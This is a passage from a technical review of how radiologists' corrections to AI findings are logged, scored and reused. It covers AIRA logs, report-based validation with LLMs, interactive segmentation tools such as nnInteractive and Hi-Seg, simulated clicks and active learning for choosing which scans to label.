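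Developers can misinterpret a correction if they don't know which of the model's marks the radiologist could see. Suppose the model gives a real nodule a probability of 0.4, but the viewer shows only marks above 0.5. The radiologist finds the nodule unaided and adds it. If the log contains only the displayed marks, the model appears to have missed the nodule, and the developers may retrain it when they should have lowered the threshold. The log should include the hidden marks, the threshold, whether the radiologist had the overlay switched on, and whether the AI results arrived before the radiologist opened the scan.

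Recording the time of each click would be more useful than recording one time for the whole file. If a radiologist accepts five marks within two seconds of opening a scan, developers might reasonably give those acceptances less weight.

Developers need only codes to compare readers, but AIRA requires the name of a human verifier. If someone else later assesses the same results, their name replaces the earlier verifier's because they take responsibility for everything in the new file. The name attached to nodule A may therefore belong to someone who changed only nodule B.

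AIRA has no single rule for whether an unassessed mark counts as accepted. A radiologist who uses it while writing a report only has to assess the findings that matter for the report, so some marks are left unassessed. When a hospital uses AIRA to monitor performance, staff must document every error, and the software may then automatically accept all other marks, with the same code as a deliberate acceptance. A training log should record automatic and deliberate acceptances separately, and should also identify marks that the radiologist never displayed.

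### Computing scores from the verdicts

Suppose a hospital's log covers 100 AI findings on chest CTs. Radiologists accepted 80, modified 12 and rejected 8, and they added 10 findings that the AI had missed. IHE counts accepted and modified findings as true positives, rejected ones as false positives and added ones as false negatives. Then

PPV = (80 + 12) / (80 + 12 + 8) = 92/100 = 0.92

Sensitivity = (80 + 12) / (80 + 12 + 10) = 92/102 = 0.90.

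The sensitivity is probably too high, because the log contains only the misses that radiologists noticed. If they also overlooked 10 findings that the AI missed, the true sensitivity is 92/112 = 0.82. Even a carefully kept log would omit those 10 findings, so the hospital would need another source to find them, such as a second reader or a later scan.

The PPV is also less certain than it looks. Suppose the software accepted 30 of the 80 findings automatically, without a radiologist looking at them. Radiologists then judged only 70 findings and confirmed 62. The true PPV could be anywhere from 0.62, if all 30 unexamined marks are wrong, to 0.92, if they are all right. A hospital could have someone check those 30 if it knew which they were, but AIRA's status codes do not identify them.

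The score also depends on what counts as correct. The status "modified" can cover both shortening a diameter by a millimetre and moving a box to another part of the lung, and IHE's definitions count both as true positives. If the hospital counted only the 80 untouched findings as correct, PPV would be 0.80 instead of 0.92. The higher figure is probably fairer for retraining a detector, since the model did find something in most of the 12 modified cases, but for an algorithm that measures nodules, those 12 changes are the main evidence of error.

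IHE also proposes two simpler measures for triggering alarms. The "prevalence of correct results" divides accepted findings by accepted plus modified ones, which gives 80/92 = 0.87. The formula leaves out rejected findings, so if the AI produced 50 false marks instead of 8, PPV would fall from 0.92 to 92/142 = 0.65, but the prevalence of correct results would still be 0.87. The "prevalence of incorrect results" adds up the rejected, modified and added findings and divides them by the same denominator. It would rise from 30/92 = 0.33 to 72/92 = 0.78, so a hospital that used these alarms would need to watch this second measure. It is not a true proportion, because it exceeds 1 when there are enough false marks.

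### Inferring corrections from the final report

Radiologists who never touch the AI's marks still write a report, and software can compare it with the AI's results. *AI Result Approval for Imaging (AIRAI)* (Kämmerer, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024), the proposal that led to AIRA, calls this implicit validation. It requires no extra clicks from the radiologist. The main difficulty, according to the proposal, is interpreting what the report leaves out. If the AI finds no pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and the report does not mention one, the radiologist may have looked and agreed, or may have missed one that the AI also missed.

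A positive AI result that the report doesn't mention is just as ambiguous. If the AI marks a small nodule and the report leaves it out, the radiologist may have rejected it, thought it too minor to mention or never noticed it. AIRA at least gives automated comparisons their own code, so developers can separate inferred verdicts from those a person gave.

The simplest comparison is a yes-or-no question about the whole scan. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) used this method to check a tool that detects brain bleeds on CT, without direct feedback from the radiologists who reported the scans. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, read the impression, the part of a report that summarises its conclusions. The team tried several ways of deciding whether the radiologist had found a bleed, including GPT-4o alone, a vote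 of the best three models and a vote of all nine. Two experienced radiologists then reviewed every case in which an LLM consensus disagreed with the bleed detector, but only a small sample of the cases in which they agreed.

Concentrating on the disagreements makes sense because even a small error rate in reading reports can produce many false ones. Suppose the AI and the radiologist really disagree on 50 of 1,000 scans, and the LLM misreads 2% of reports. It would miss 1 of the 50 real disagreements and report 19 false ones among the other 950 scans. Of the 68 disagreements on its list, 28% would be false. The list is a good way to choose scans for a person to review, but training on it unchecked would be unwise.

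A yes-or-no answer also hides errors when a scan has several findings. *Deep Learning-Based Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (2025), a Thai study, compared radiologists' reports with an AI model's findings in more detail. If both reported lesions, the result was labelled "accept" when the lesions matched, "edit" when they partly matched and "add" when the report contained extra ones. On scans with biopsy results, 83.47% of the model's classifications agreed with the radiologists' reports, which can themselves be wrong.

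The Thai categories sound like AIRA's but do not always mean the same thing. If the report describes a lesion and the model found nothing, the case is a "reject" in the Thai study, whereas the lesion would be "added" under AIRA. Developers who pooled the two datasets without translating the labels would count some missed cancers as false alarms.

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to compare two reports finding by finding. The LLM extracts the findings from each report, pairs those that mean the same thing and grades each pair on ten clinical attributes. It then gives every matched or unmatched finding a verdict and a level of clinical significance. RadMatch is designed to score AI-drafted reports, but the same steps could pair a list of AI findings with a radiologist's report. Because it records each match, a person can check where a score came from. The result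 lacks coordinates for anything the AI missed, so it can help retrain a model that labels scans, but retraining one that draws boxes would take further work.

Hospitals can apply such methods to old reports as well as new ones. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) used an LLM to convert a hospital archive of free-text reports into structured data. The software produced no output for 75,452 reports. If long or unusual reports fail more often, a training set built this way will have too few unusual cases. The team had readers rate and correct the output to test its quality. This is quicker than structuring each report from scratch, but readers who start from the software's answer may overlook what it left out.

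Even perfect reading of the reports would not make the reports right. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study from 2025, followed three tools for detecting brain bleeds through more than 15 months of routine use. Measured against the study's reference diagnoses, the tools had these scores, calculated from the published counts:

| Tool | Sensitivity | PPV |
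|---|---|---|
| AI-1 | 565/580 = 97.4% | 565/718 = 78.7% |
| AI-2 | 227/238 = 95.4% | 227/307 = 73.9% |
| AI-3 | 264/283 = 93.3% | 264/324 = 81.5% |

The study also shows bleeds that the AI found and the radiologist did not report. One was a small bleed beneath the brain's outer covering. The AI marked only part of it and assigned it to the wrong type. Another, in a patient who had fallen, was between the skull and that covering, and the AI outlined it successfully.

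A program that compared the AI with the reports would count both as false alarms. In a hypothetical case where radiologists had not reported 20 of the 264 bleeds that AI-3 correctly flagged, its PPV measured against the reports would be 244/324, or 75.3%, instead of 81.5%. Retraining on those 20 scans with the reports as the right answers would teach the model to ignore real bleeds.

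## Correcting outlines with clicks, boxes and scribbles

Written reports can't supply the corrected outlines that developers need to retrain an outlining model, and drawing them by hand is slow because the annotator has to trace the edge of a structure on every slice where it appears. The CT scans in *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks* (Rojas-Pizarro, Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues, 2026) have 158 to 389 slices each, spaced 1 mm apart in the chest and 2.5 mm apart in the abdomen, so a nodule 13 mm tall appears on about 13 slices and a liver 20 cm tall on about 80.

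In *nnInteractive*, Isensee, Rokuss and colleagues (2025) timed experts outlining 12 tumours by hand and found an average of 635 seconds per tumour. *MedSAM2* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar 526 seconds per lesion on CT, but that figure comes from one radiologist and five cases, and the team favoured large lesions. Interactive segmentation shortens this work. The user marks where the outline is wrong, and a model redraws it to fit the mark.

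### From a click to a new outline

In Hi-Seg, a tool described in *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* (Dong, Chi and colleagues, 2026), the user corrects the AI's outline of a lung nodule by clicking on the image. If the outline misses a bulge on one side and spills into the chest wall on the other, the user left-clicks on the bulge to include it, then right-clicks on the chest wall to exclude it. The model redraws the outline after each click, and the user continues until satisfied. The tool then saves the final outline and the sequence of clicks.

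Hi-Seg uses Segment Anything, which processes the image and the clicks separately. A large network first converts the image into a numerical summary, which is slow but only has to happen once per image. A small network converts the clicks into numbers, and another combines them with the summary and the previous outline to give each pixel a probability of belonging to the nodule. Pixels above a threshold form the new outline. Only the small networks run again after each click, so the user hardly waits.

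Other models treat the clicks as extra images. DeepGrow, one of the models in *MONAI Label* (Diaz-Pinto, Alle and colleagues, 2022), receives the scan plus two grids of the same size, one for "include" clicks and one for "exclude" clicks. Each grid is zero except for a soft spot around each click. nnInteractive also uses pairs of grids, with one pair for clicks, one for scribbles, and one shared by boxes and lassos (loose freehand loops). It also receives its own latest outline. Each new mark weakens all earlier ones by 10%. The whole network has to run again after each mark, but the marks can influence every stage of the processing. On a fast graphics card, each run takes 0.12 to 0.2 seconds for a small structure and about 1.2 seconds for a liver.

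nnInteractive saves the most labour by working in three dimensions. The user draws on one slice, viewed from any of three directions, and the model returns an outline for the whole structure.

### Training on simulated clicks

A model has to learn how to respond to clicks, and its training requires far more of them than people could supply. nnInteractive's training data contain 717,148 outlined objects, and the useful clicks depend on the mistakes the model is making at the time. Developers therefore write a program that plays the user. It already has the correct outline, and it works roughly like this:

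1. The program places a first mark on the object.
2. The model draws an outline, and training adjusts its parameters to bring the outline closer to the correct one.
3. The program compares the two outlines and finds the regions that the model missed or wrongly included.
4. It picks one of these regions at random, with larger regions more likely, and places an "include" or "exclude" mark there.
5. The model redraws the outline, and the cycle repeats.

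For clicks, Isensee and colleagues set the probability of choosing voxel x in the error region V as

p(x) = D(x)^α / Σ D(z)^α, with the sum over all voxels z in V.

D is the voxel's depth inside the region, scaled so the deepest voxel has a value of 1. If α = 1, the deepest voxel is twice as likely to be clicked as one at half that depth. If α = 8, it is 256 times as likely, so nearly all the clicks land near the middle. The team used both settings. It also distorted the simulated boxes, lassos and scribbles at random, and gave the simulated users different habits: one changes the kind of mark every time, another keeps to one kind for several rounds, and a third never changes.

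A user who clicks on a liver tumour could mean the tumour alone or the liver with the tumour in it. Isensee and colleagues varied the correct outlines during training to include such alternatives, so that the user can add marks to show which one they want. DeepEdit, another model in MONAI Label, trains without clicks half the time, so it can draft an outline unaided and then respond to corrections.

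### Adapting to a single scan

nnInteractive, like Segment Anything, keeps its parameters fixed while people use it, whereas BIFSeg, from 2018, adjusts its parameters to the scan being corrected. Sporring reports how this compared with a conditional random field, a standard way of refining an outline without changing the network. Both methods started from the same outlines of brain tumours and used the same scribbles. For the tumour core, BIFSeg reached a Dice score of 0.875 and the conditional random field 0.859. For the whole tumour, the scores were 0.881 and 0.852. These are modest gains from a fair comparison, since the methods differed only in how they used the corrections.

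The disadvantage is that the computer must do some training while the user waits. nnInteractive and MedSAM2 rely instead on very broad training beforehand.

### MONAI Label joins outlining to retraining

MONAI Label is free, open-source software that connects a viewer to a server running the models. Users can work in OHIF, the viewer that LibreHealth also uses, or in 3D Slicer, a desktop program for medical images. The server can fetch scans from a PACS and retrain the model in the background as users submit finished outlines.

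Diaz-Pinto and colleagues demonstrated this on CT scans of the spleen. A user outlined 11 scans to train DeepGrow, then outlined more with its help. The team measured the Dice score at four stages for two versions of DeepGrow, one that works slice by slice (2D) and one that outlines the whole organ (3D). The minutes per scan in this table are calculated from the published totals.

| Stage | Scans outlined so far | Minutes per new scan | Dice, 2D | Dice, 3D |
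|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 25 | 0.891 | 0.730 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 0.924 | 0.873 |
| 3 | 26 | 4.5 | 0.948 | 0.945 |
| 4 | 36 | 1.5 | 0.967 | 0.959 |

The Dice gains are large, but the reported scan counts are inconsistent. The dataset has 41 scans, so training on 36 would leave five for testing, yet the text lists six test scans and a note to the results lists nine. Either a count is wrong or some test scans were also in the training set, which would inflate the scores. DeepGrow needs clicks to draw an outline, so the Dice scores presumably depend on simulated clicks.

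The time savings are even harder to interpret, because one table lists DeepGrow's minutes per scan beside running totals for the manual tools, so that "1 - 2.5 mins" appears next to 900 minutes of painting. Across all four stages, the user spent 365 minutes with DeepGrow, about 19% less than the 450 minutes a conventional contouring tool would have taken for the same 36 scans. The tenfold speed-up that Diaz-Pinto and colleagues report applies only to the last stage.

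A simpler tool in the same experiment took less time overall. It turns a few scribbles into an outline without training on earlier scans, and it took about two minutes per scan, or 72 minutes for all 36. DeepGrow was half a minute faster per scan by the end, but at that rate the user would have to outline nearly 600 more scans to make up the 293 minutes lost earlier. This comparison assumes that the two tools give equally good outlines, and it leaves out the 90 to 360 minutes of computing that DeepGrow's training took at each stage, although that could run overnight.

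Sporring treats these results as a demonstration of the workflow, because the experiment was not a controlled comparison of ways to choose scans and the results come without margins of error.

### MedSAM2 and nnInteractive

MedSAM2 treats the slices of a scan as frames of a video. Ma and colleagues built it by fine-tuning SAM 2, the successor to Segment Anything that follows objects through video, on more than 455,000 3D medical images with outlines. To outline a lesion, the user draws a box around it on its middle slice, where it is usually widest. The model outlines the lesion on that slice, and the user corrects the outline and marks the lesion's top and bottom slices. The model then works outwards from the middle in both directions, using a memory of up to eight slices to keep the outline consistent. Finally, the user corrects the 3D result. Ma and colleagues built large sets of outlined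 lesions this way, retraining the model between rounds.

On test scans, MedSAM2 had median Dice scores of 0.87 for CT lesions, 0.88 for MRI lesions and 0.89 for CT organs when given only a box on the middle slice. Boxes work less well for thin, branching structures such as blood vessels, because these fill little of the box.

Isensee and colleagues tested nnInteractive on 14 datasets not used in training. After one simulated click and five more to correct mistakes, its average Dice score was above 0.70 and 0.11 higher than the best competing model's. Clicks were its weakest kind of input. Lassos gave the best results at every stage, and the researchers judge that drawing a lasso takes about as much effort as drawing a box. Boxes gave a good first outline but were too coarse for later repairs, and after five rounds of correction scribbles gave better results than boxes.

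The team also tried nnInteractive with doctors on the 12 tumours mentioned earlier. The average time fell by 72%, from 635 to 179 seconds. The assisted outlines had a median Dice score of 0.794 against a specialist's manual outlines and 0.853 against those of a resident (a doctor in specialist training). The specialist's and resident's outlines scored 0.842 against each other. Isensee and colleagues found no significant difference between these levels of agreement and conclude that the tool performs at expert level. But 12 tumours are too few to rule out a real difference, and the assisted outlines' score against the specialist's was the lowest of the three.

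A comparison across several hospitals gave lower scores. The review *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) reports its median Dice scores for tumours in five parts of the body, on images from MRI scanners built into radiotherapy machines. nnInteractive scored 0.75, MedSAM 2 (a name two different models share) scored 0.70 and SAM 2 without medical training scored 0.54. These figures average over many kinds of prompt, so they aren't directly comparable with the developers' own results.

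The review also notes that clicks work for a tumour that is visible on the scan, but they can't convey clinical reasoning to the model. Radiotherapy planners use that reasoning, along with guidelines, to decide the edge of the wider region where cancer cells may have spread unseen.

*VISTA3D* (2025) notes that clicking on every organ in every scan would also be too much work for large collections. Its model therefore outlines structures automatically and uses clicks to edit the results, which is closer to how a radiologist would correct an AI annotation in the clinic. The paper reports that even a fine-tuned SAM 2 performed worse than this model on complicated 3D structures. A newer model, *SAMI3D-DW* (2026), is meant for any 3D medical image.

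### Hi-Seg and the nodules where help failed

Dong and colleagues tested Hi-Seg with five people. One was a radiologist with 12 years of experience, one was a fifth-year medical student, and three had no medical background and received 90 minutes of teaching about lung nodules. All five practised with the tool for 90 minutes. They then outlined 1,019 nodules twice, once by hand and once with Hi-Seg, at least four weeks apart. For each nodule they outlined three flat slices, viewed from above, the front and the side, so the times below are much shorter than for a full 3D outline.

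| Annotator | Dice by hand | Dice with Hi-Seg | Seconds by hand | Seconds with Hi-Seg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 0.853 | 0.865 | 14.5 | 15.0 |
| Medical student | 0.842 | 0.852 | 25.3 | 17.5 |
| Non-medical annotators (average) | 0.811 | 0.841 | 22.2 | 16.4 |

The least experienced annotators gained the most from Hi-Seg. Using it, the non-medical annotators were about as accurate as the student working by hand and took about a third less time. The radiologist became slightly more accurate but no faster.

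On nodules under 15 mm, Hi-Seg increased the radiologist's time from 10.1 to 14.1 seconds and the student's from 14.5 to 19.4. On larger nodules, it reduced the student's time from 29.2 to 16.9 seconds. Small nodules are quick to trace, so there is little time to save, and the user still has to place clicks and check the results.

Hi-Seg did not help with ground-glass nodules, which look like a faint haze and have no sharp edge. The five annotators' average Dice score on the 53 ground-glass nodules was 0.69 both by hand and with Hi-Seg. Dong and colleagues counted an outline as a failure if its Dice score was 0.5 or lower. The non-medical annotators failed on 20.1% of ground-glass nodules by hand and 22.0% with Hi-Seg. The student failed on 11.3% either way, and the radiologist failed on one nodule by hand and two with Hi-Seg. Dong and colleagues suggest that non-medical annotators could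 draft most outlines while radiologists check them and take over difficult cases such as ground-glass nodules.

Hi-Seg did not reduce the non-medical annotators' overall failure rate either, which across all nodules was 3.5% by hand and 3.7% with the tool. Their higher average Dice scores must therefore come mostly from more accurate edges on nodules they could already outline.

Even the gain in tidiness may be partly an artefact of how the reference outlines were made. For these nodules, software drafted the outlines and a radiologist redrew only the unsatisfactory ones. A model's outline might therefore match the reference better than a hand-drawn one does, even if both are equally good.

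### Real clicks are less efficient than simulated ones

Most published results for interactive models rely on simulated clicks, because a live test needs people to click again for every model and every round. The usual simulation clicks in the centre of the largest error. *RClicks* (Antonov, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this matches where people really click, using everyday photographs instead of scans. It collected 475,544 clicks from online workers, who saw an object or an error region and then clicked on it. It then fitted a model that predicts where people are likely to click.

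Antonov and colleagues used the predicted clicks to test how many clicks existing segmentation models needed to reach an overlap equivalent to a Dice score of about 0.95. The models needed about 5% to 29% more clicks with realistic clicks than with the usual simulation. Some also depended heavily on where the user clicked. Clicks in unusual places raised the count by 3% to 79% compared with clicks in the most popular places.

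A tool saves less time when users need more clicks than a simulation predicts. In an invented example, a nodule takes 60 seconds to trace by hand, each click takes three seconds, and the simulation predicts ten clicks. The predicted time is 30 seconds, a saving of 50%. With 29% more clicks, the tool takes 38.7 seconds and saves about 35%. The percentages may differ for radiologists working on scans, because nobody in the RClicks experiment was outlining a tumour.

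In Hi-Seg, by contrast, human users did better than simulated ones, but they could also continue until they were satisfied. The simulated users stopped after a fixed number of clicks, typically two or three per image. After one round of prompting Segment Anything, both groups had an average Dice score of 0.65. After repeated rounds, the humans reached 0.85 and the simulated users 0.71.

The humans had also learned how the model responds to clicks. When the radiologist outlined the same nodule seven times, the number of clicks fell from 14 on the first attempt to three on the last two. Remembering the scan may explain part of the drop, but the radiologist also learned to place "exclude" clicks close to the nodule's edge, where they removed more of the unwanted area. The workers in the RClicks experiment could not learn this because they never saw a model respond to their clicks.

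Counting clicks also leaves out the time people spend looking. A simulation has the correct outline, so it can locate the largest error at once. A radiologist has to scroll through the slices to find the error and then decide where the edge of the nodule is. Hi-Seg's users typically needed about seven clicks for the three slices of a nodule, but the radiologist still took slightly longer with it than when outlining by hand.

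## Choosing which scans to correct: active learning and machine teaching

Doctors using nnInteractive took about three minutes to outline each tumour. At that rate, 100,000 tumours would still take about 5,000 hours, so developers have to decide which scans radiologists should correct. In active learning, the model being trained selects the scans, while in machine teaching a person selects them with that model in mind.

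### One measurement and one cut-off

Suppose a single measurement ranks 1,000 scans, and every scan above some cut-off is abnormal. Radiologists can label any scan as normal or abnormal, and the developers want to find the cut-off with as few labels as possible. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) used a version of this problem to show how much the choice of examples matters. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) later worked through it in more detail.

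If the developers choose scans at random, they find the cut-off slowly. After 100 labels, an average of about 18 unlabelled scans lie between the highest scan known to be normal and the lowest known to be abnormal, and the cut-off could be anywhere among them. After 500 labels, about two remain. To be certain of the cut-off, the developers need labels for the two scans on either side of it, and it takes about 950 random labels to have a 90% chance of getting both.

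A model that chooses which scans to have labeled can start with the middle one. If that scan is abnormal, the cut-off lies below it, and the model can ignore the upper half. Each label halves the remaining range, so ten labels are enough.

A teacher who already knows the cut-off needs only two examples, the highest normal scan and the lowest abnormal one. Any learner that puts its cut-off between them will classify every scan correctly. With a million scans instead of 1,000, the model would need 20 queries, but the teacher would still need only two examples.

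These numbers hold only if every label is right. If radiologists mislabel one scan in ten, the chance that all ten answers are right is only 35%, and a single wrong answer sends the search permanently into the wrong half. Having three radiologists label each queried scan and taking the majority vote raises the chance of success to 75%, using 30 labels. With five radiologists it is 92%, using 50 labels, which is still far fewer than random labelling needs. But real labelling errors are probably most common near the cut-off, where the search makes most of its queries and the teacher finds both examples. Extra votes won't help if experts split evenly on these borderline scans.

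Extra measurements also complicate the search. With two, the boundary between normal and abnormal is a line that can tilt as well as shift, so there is no middle scan to start from, and one label rarely eliminates half of the possible boundaries. A deep network may have millions of parameters, and nobody can list all its possible boundaries. In practice, active learning therefore uses approximate scores of how useful each label would be.

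For some learners, the teacher keeps its advantage even when each example has many measurements. Zhu and colleagues show that two examples can teach a flat boundary to a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. The teacher chooses the two examples so that the boundary cuts the line between them in half at a right angle. But the teacher has to know the boundary exactly, and a real archive may not contain such a pair of scans. Other tasks need more examples as the number of measurements grows. For instance, teaching a bell-shaped distribution over d measurements takes d + 1 examples.

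### Selecting from an archive or from the day's scans

In the most common form of active learning, pool-based selection, the developers have an archive of unlabelled scans and repeat this cycle:

1. Radiologists label a small starting set.
2. The developers train the model on all the labels collected so far.
3. The software scores every unlabelled scan by how useful its label is likely to be.
4. Radiologists label the highest-scoring scans, or correct the model's annotations on them.
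5. The cycle returns to step 2 until the model is good enough or the money runs out.

In stream-based selection, the software decides whether to request a label for each scan as it arrives. Luo and colleagues give the example of a model that requests labels only for brain MRI scans on which it can't easily tell whether there is a tumour. This suits a reading room, because the radiologist already has the scan open. But the software can't compare the scan with more useful ones that may arrive later, and it may miss patterns that are visible only across the whole collection. Pool-based selection avoids these problems, but the model must run on the entire archive in every round. Luo and colleagues think that it often gives the best balance. They also describe a method that generates artificial scans for experts to label, but doubt that busy radiologists should spend time on them.

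### Entropy, disagreement and diversity

The simplest scores measure how unsure the model is. Predictive entropy does this with the formula

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), with the sum over all possible labels c,

where p(c) is the probability that the model gives to label c. With two possible labels, entropy is highest at 50/50, where it is 1 bit. It falls to 0.47 bits at 90/10 and 0.14 bits at 98/2. A model that gives a real nodule a probability of only 0.02 therefore gets a low entropy score, and the software will leave that scan near the bottom of the list. This is a serious weakness in overconfident models, because their confident mistakes are the ones that most need correcting.

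Entropy also does not distinguish a gap in the model's training from an image that is truly ambiguous. *BALD-SAM* (2026), which applies active learning to the choice of prompts for interactive segmentation, explains how a score called BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement) tries to separate the two. BALD compares several candidate models that all fit the existing labels:

BALD = (entropy of the candidates' average prediction) − (average entropy of their separate predictions).

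Suppose there are two candidates, and each gives a probability that a spot on a chest CT is a nodule:

| Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Predictive entropy is the same for all three spots, because the average prediction for each is 0.5. BALD gives the first spot a score of zero because both candidates predict 0.5, so a label would not help to choose between them. In the last row, one of the candidates must be wrong, and a single label will show which.

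*Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) describes a way to get the candidate models without training each one separately. One network is run many times with a different random part switched off each time, so each run acts as a slightly different model. On images of handwritten digits, random selection needed 835 labels to reach a 5% error rate, predictive entropy needed 355 and BALD needed 335. The best score, which was also simpler than entropy or BALD, was one minus the probability of the most likely answer, and it needed 295. BALD's more elaborate calculation therefore made little difference on this task. Digits are also much easier to label than scans, which are often ambiguous.

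For segmentation, the software can score a small 3D block of a scan, called a patch, by averaging the entropy or BALD values of its voxels.

*BatchBALD* (2019) points out that BALD was meant to select one case at a time, with retraining after each label. Deep networks take too long to retrain that often, so developers usually select a batch of the highest-scoring cases. The top 20 patches might all lie along the hazy edge of one tumour, and once a radiologist had outlined the first, outlining the other 19 would add little.

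Diversity selection avoids such repeats by choosing cases that differ from each other. A network first turns each scan into a list of numbers, called features, so that similar scans have similar lists. One common rule then picks the scan that is farthest from everything chosen so far:

next scan = the x with the largest value of min d(x, s), taken over all chosen scans s,

where d is the distance between two feature lists. For example, if five scans have a single feature with values 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the software starts with 0, it next picks 10 and then 2. The rule spreads the labels out, but it is also attracted to oddities, such as a scan full of metal artefacts. Clustering rules are more cautious. They sort the scans into groups and take a typical scan from each.

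Developers can also add random noise to the uncertainty scores, so that the batch includes some cases from further down the list.

### The claim of 90% savings

Bangert, Moon and colleagues (2021) made one of the boldest claims for active learning in *Active Learning Performance in Labeling Radiology Images Is 90% Effective*. The 90% figure comes from a worked example. If three people each label 100,000 images at 10 minutes per image, the job takes about 24 person-years. If radiologists instead label only 10% of the images by hand and spend 20 seconds checking the model's labels on each of the rest, it takes 3.2 person-years, a saving of 87%. With only one checker per image, the saving is 89%.

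The example assumes that 10% of the labels are enough, so only the three case studies can provide evidence for the claim. Only one of these used radiology images, a set of 15,521 chest X-rays. With 5% of them labelled, the model distinguished Covid-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 93.7% when all of them were labelled. The second study used microscope images of breast cancer cells. The model reached 85% accuracy with 16% of the labels, while random selection needed 36%, so active learning required 56% fewer labels.

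The third study reports a 93% reduction in labelling, because the model judged the cleanliness of the colon with 98% accuracy when only 400 of the 5,525 images were labelled. That reduction is relative to labelling every image. A random sample might also have done well, because the images came from only 21 colonoscopy videos and neighbouring frames look very similar. In all three studies the model assigned one label to a whole image, which usually takes a person seconds. The 10 minutes in the worked example are realistic for drawing outlines, which none of the studies tested. All five researchers worked for Samsung SDS America.

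Other large reported savings are also measured against labelling the full dataset. Luo and colleagues cite studies in which labelling 5% to 50% of a dataset gave about the same accuracy as labelling all of it. *Deep learning model for pleural effusion detection via active learning and pseudo-labeling* reports that radiologists labelled only 1,289 of 8,053 chest X-rays, or 16%, and the model labelled the rest. Accuracy was 95%, compared with 97% when radiologists labelled every X-ray. That is a good result for about a sixth of the labelling, although it means five errors per 100 X-rays instead of three.

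Comparing active learning with full labelling doesn't separate the effect of choosing particular scans from the effect of labelling fewer. Models usually learn less from each additional label, so even a random 16% of a dataset may give most of the accuracy of the full set. The benefit of active learning is the accuracy it adds over a random sample that takes the same amount of work.

### Stronger random baselines

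*nnActive* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2025) compared five uncertainty-based selection methods, including predictive entropy and BALD, with three kinds of random selection for 3D segmentation. The researchers trained over 7,500 models on four sets of scans, with a small, a medium and a large labelling budget for each set. Each experiment had five rounds. The researchers already had outlines for every scan and revealed the relevant ones when a method selected a patch.

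All five methods beat plain random selection, each by a statistically significant margin in over 37% of the comparisons. Organs and tumours fill only a small part of most scans, so many random patches contain nothing to outline.

The researchers also tried a better kind of random selection, which places two-thirds of the patches on or at the edge of a randomly chosen structure and the rest anywhere. This imitates a person who glances at the scan, finds a kidney and outlines a piece of it. None of the five methods reliably beat this rule. Predictive entropy came closest, performing better than the rule slightly more often than it performed worse.

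Active learning helped with kidney tumours and with the hippocampus, a small structure in the brain, but made little difference for the heart. On scans with 15 abdominal organs, it did worse than foreground-aware random selection. The active learning methods repeatedly selected similar patches and under-sampled the small adrenal glands, and some of the resulting models scored a Dice of 0 on those glands. For kidney tumours, foreground-aware random selection included too little of the surrounding tissue, so the model marked tumours where there were none.

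The foreground-aware rule may have an unfair advantage with small tumours, because the experiment used the existing outlines to place its patches. A radiologist would first have to find the tumour, which can be the hardest part of the job. This is hardly a problem for a liver or a kidney, which anyone with a little training can find in seconds.

The same group then built a method, ClaSP PE, to fix the weaknesses it had found. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2026) starts from predictive entropy and makes two changes. It spreads 66% of the patches equally over the structures that the model predicts, so that small organs are not underrepresented. It also adds random noise to the scores, with more in the early rounds, when the model's scores are least reliable.

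On the nnActive benchmark, ClaSP PE was the only active learning method with a higher average Dice score than the foreground-aware rules. It still lost about a fifth of its comparisons with the stronger of these rules. Nearly all of those losses were on the 15 abdominal organs at the smallest budget of 200 patches, which allows fewer than 14 per organ.

The researchers then tested ClaSP PE on four new datasets without adjusting it to them. These are the Dice scores after the last round:

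| Structures | Plain random | Foreground-aware random | Predictive entropy | ClaSP PE | All training scans labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver and its tumours | 0.524 | 0.501 | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.773 |
| Abdominal organs | 0.780 | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.784 | 0.807 |
| Teeth and jaws | 0.643 | 0.686 | 0.720 | 0.715 | 0.726 |
| Breast tumours | 0.582 | 0.451 | 0.647 | 0.686 | 0.710 |

ClaSP PE beat both kinds of random selection on all four datasets. Its lead was large for liver and breast tumours but negligible for abdominal organs, where plain random selection came within 0.004 of it. This makes sense because nearly every abdominal scan contains the same organs in about the same places, while a random patch will usually miss a tumour. Foreground-aware random selection did worse than plain random selection on both tumour datasets.

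This is good evidence that active learning can help with segmentation, but the same group designed both the method and the benchmark, and other teams have yet to confirm the result. The experiments also used existing outlines instead of a human annotator. Radiologists tire and disagree with each other, especially about the hazy edges that get high uncertainty scores.

Results from related fields also point to moderate gains. On microscope slides from 50 patients, the best selection rule in *Slide-Level Active Learning Reduces Annotation Burden in H&E images* (2026) reached a Dice score of 0.77, against 0.73 for random selection. In *Comparison of active learning algorithms in classifying head computed tomography reports*, which used the text of radiology reports, selecting reports by uncertainty score reduced the number of labels needed by 15.4% to 40.5%, while selecting them by their distance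 from each other did worse than random selection. Developers planning a labelling budget should expect savings of this size rather than 90%.

A team that uses active learning on a new task can't tell how much labeling it has avoided without also labeling a second, randomly chosen set of scans, which would take the work it was trying to avoid. Lüth and colleagues call this the validation paradox. Developers therefore have to choose a method based on how well it worked on other people's data.

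### The first round

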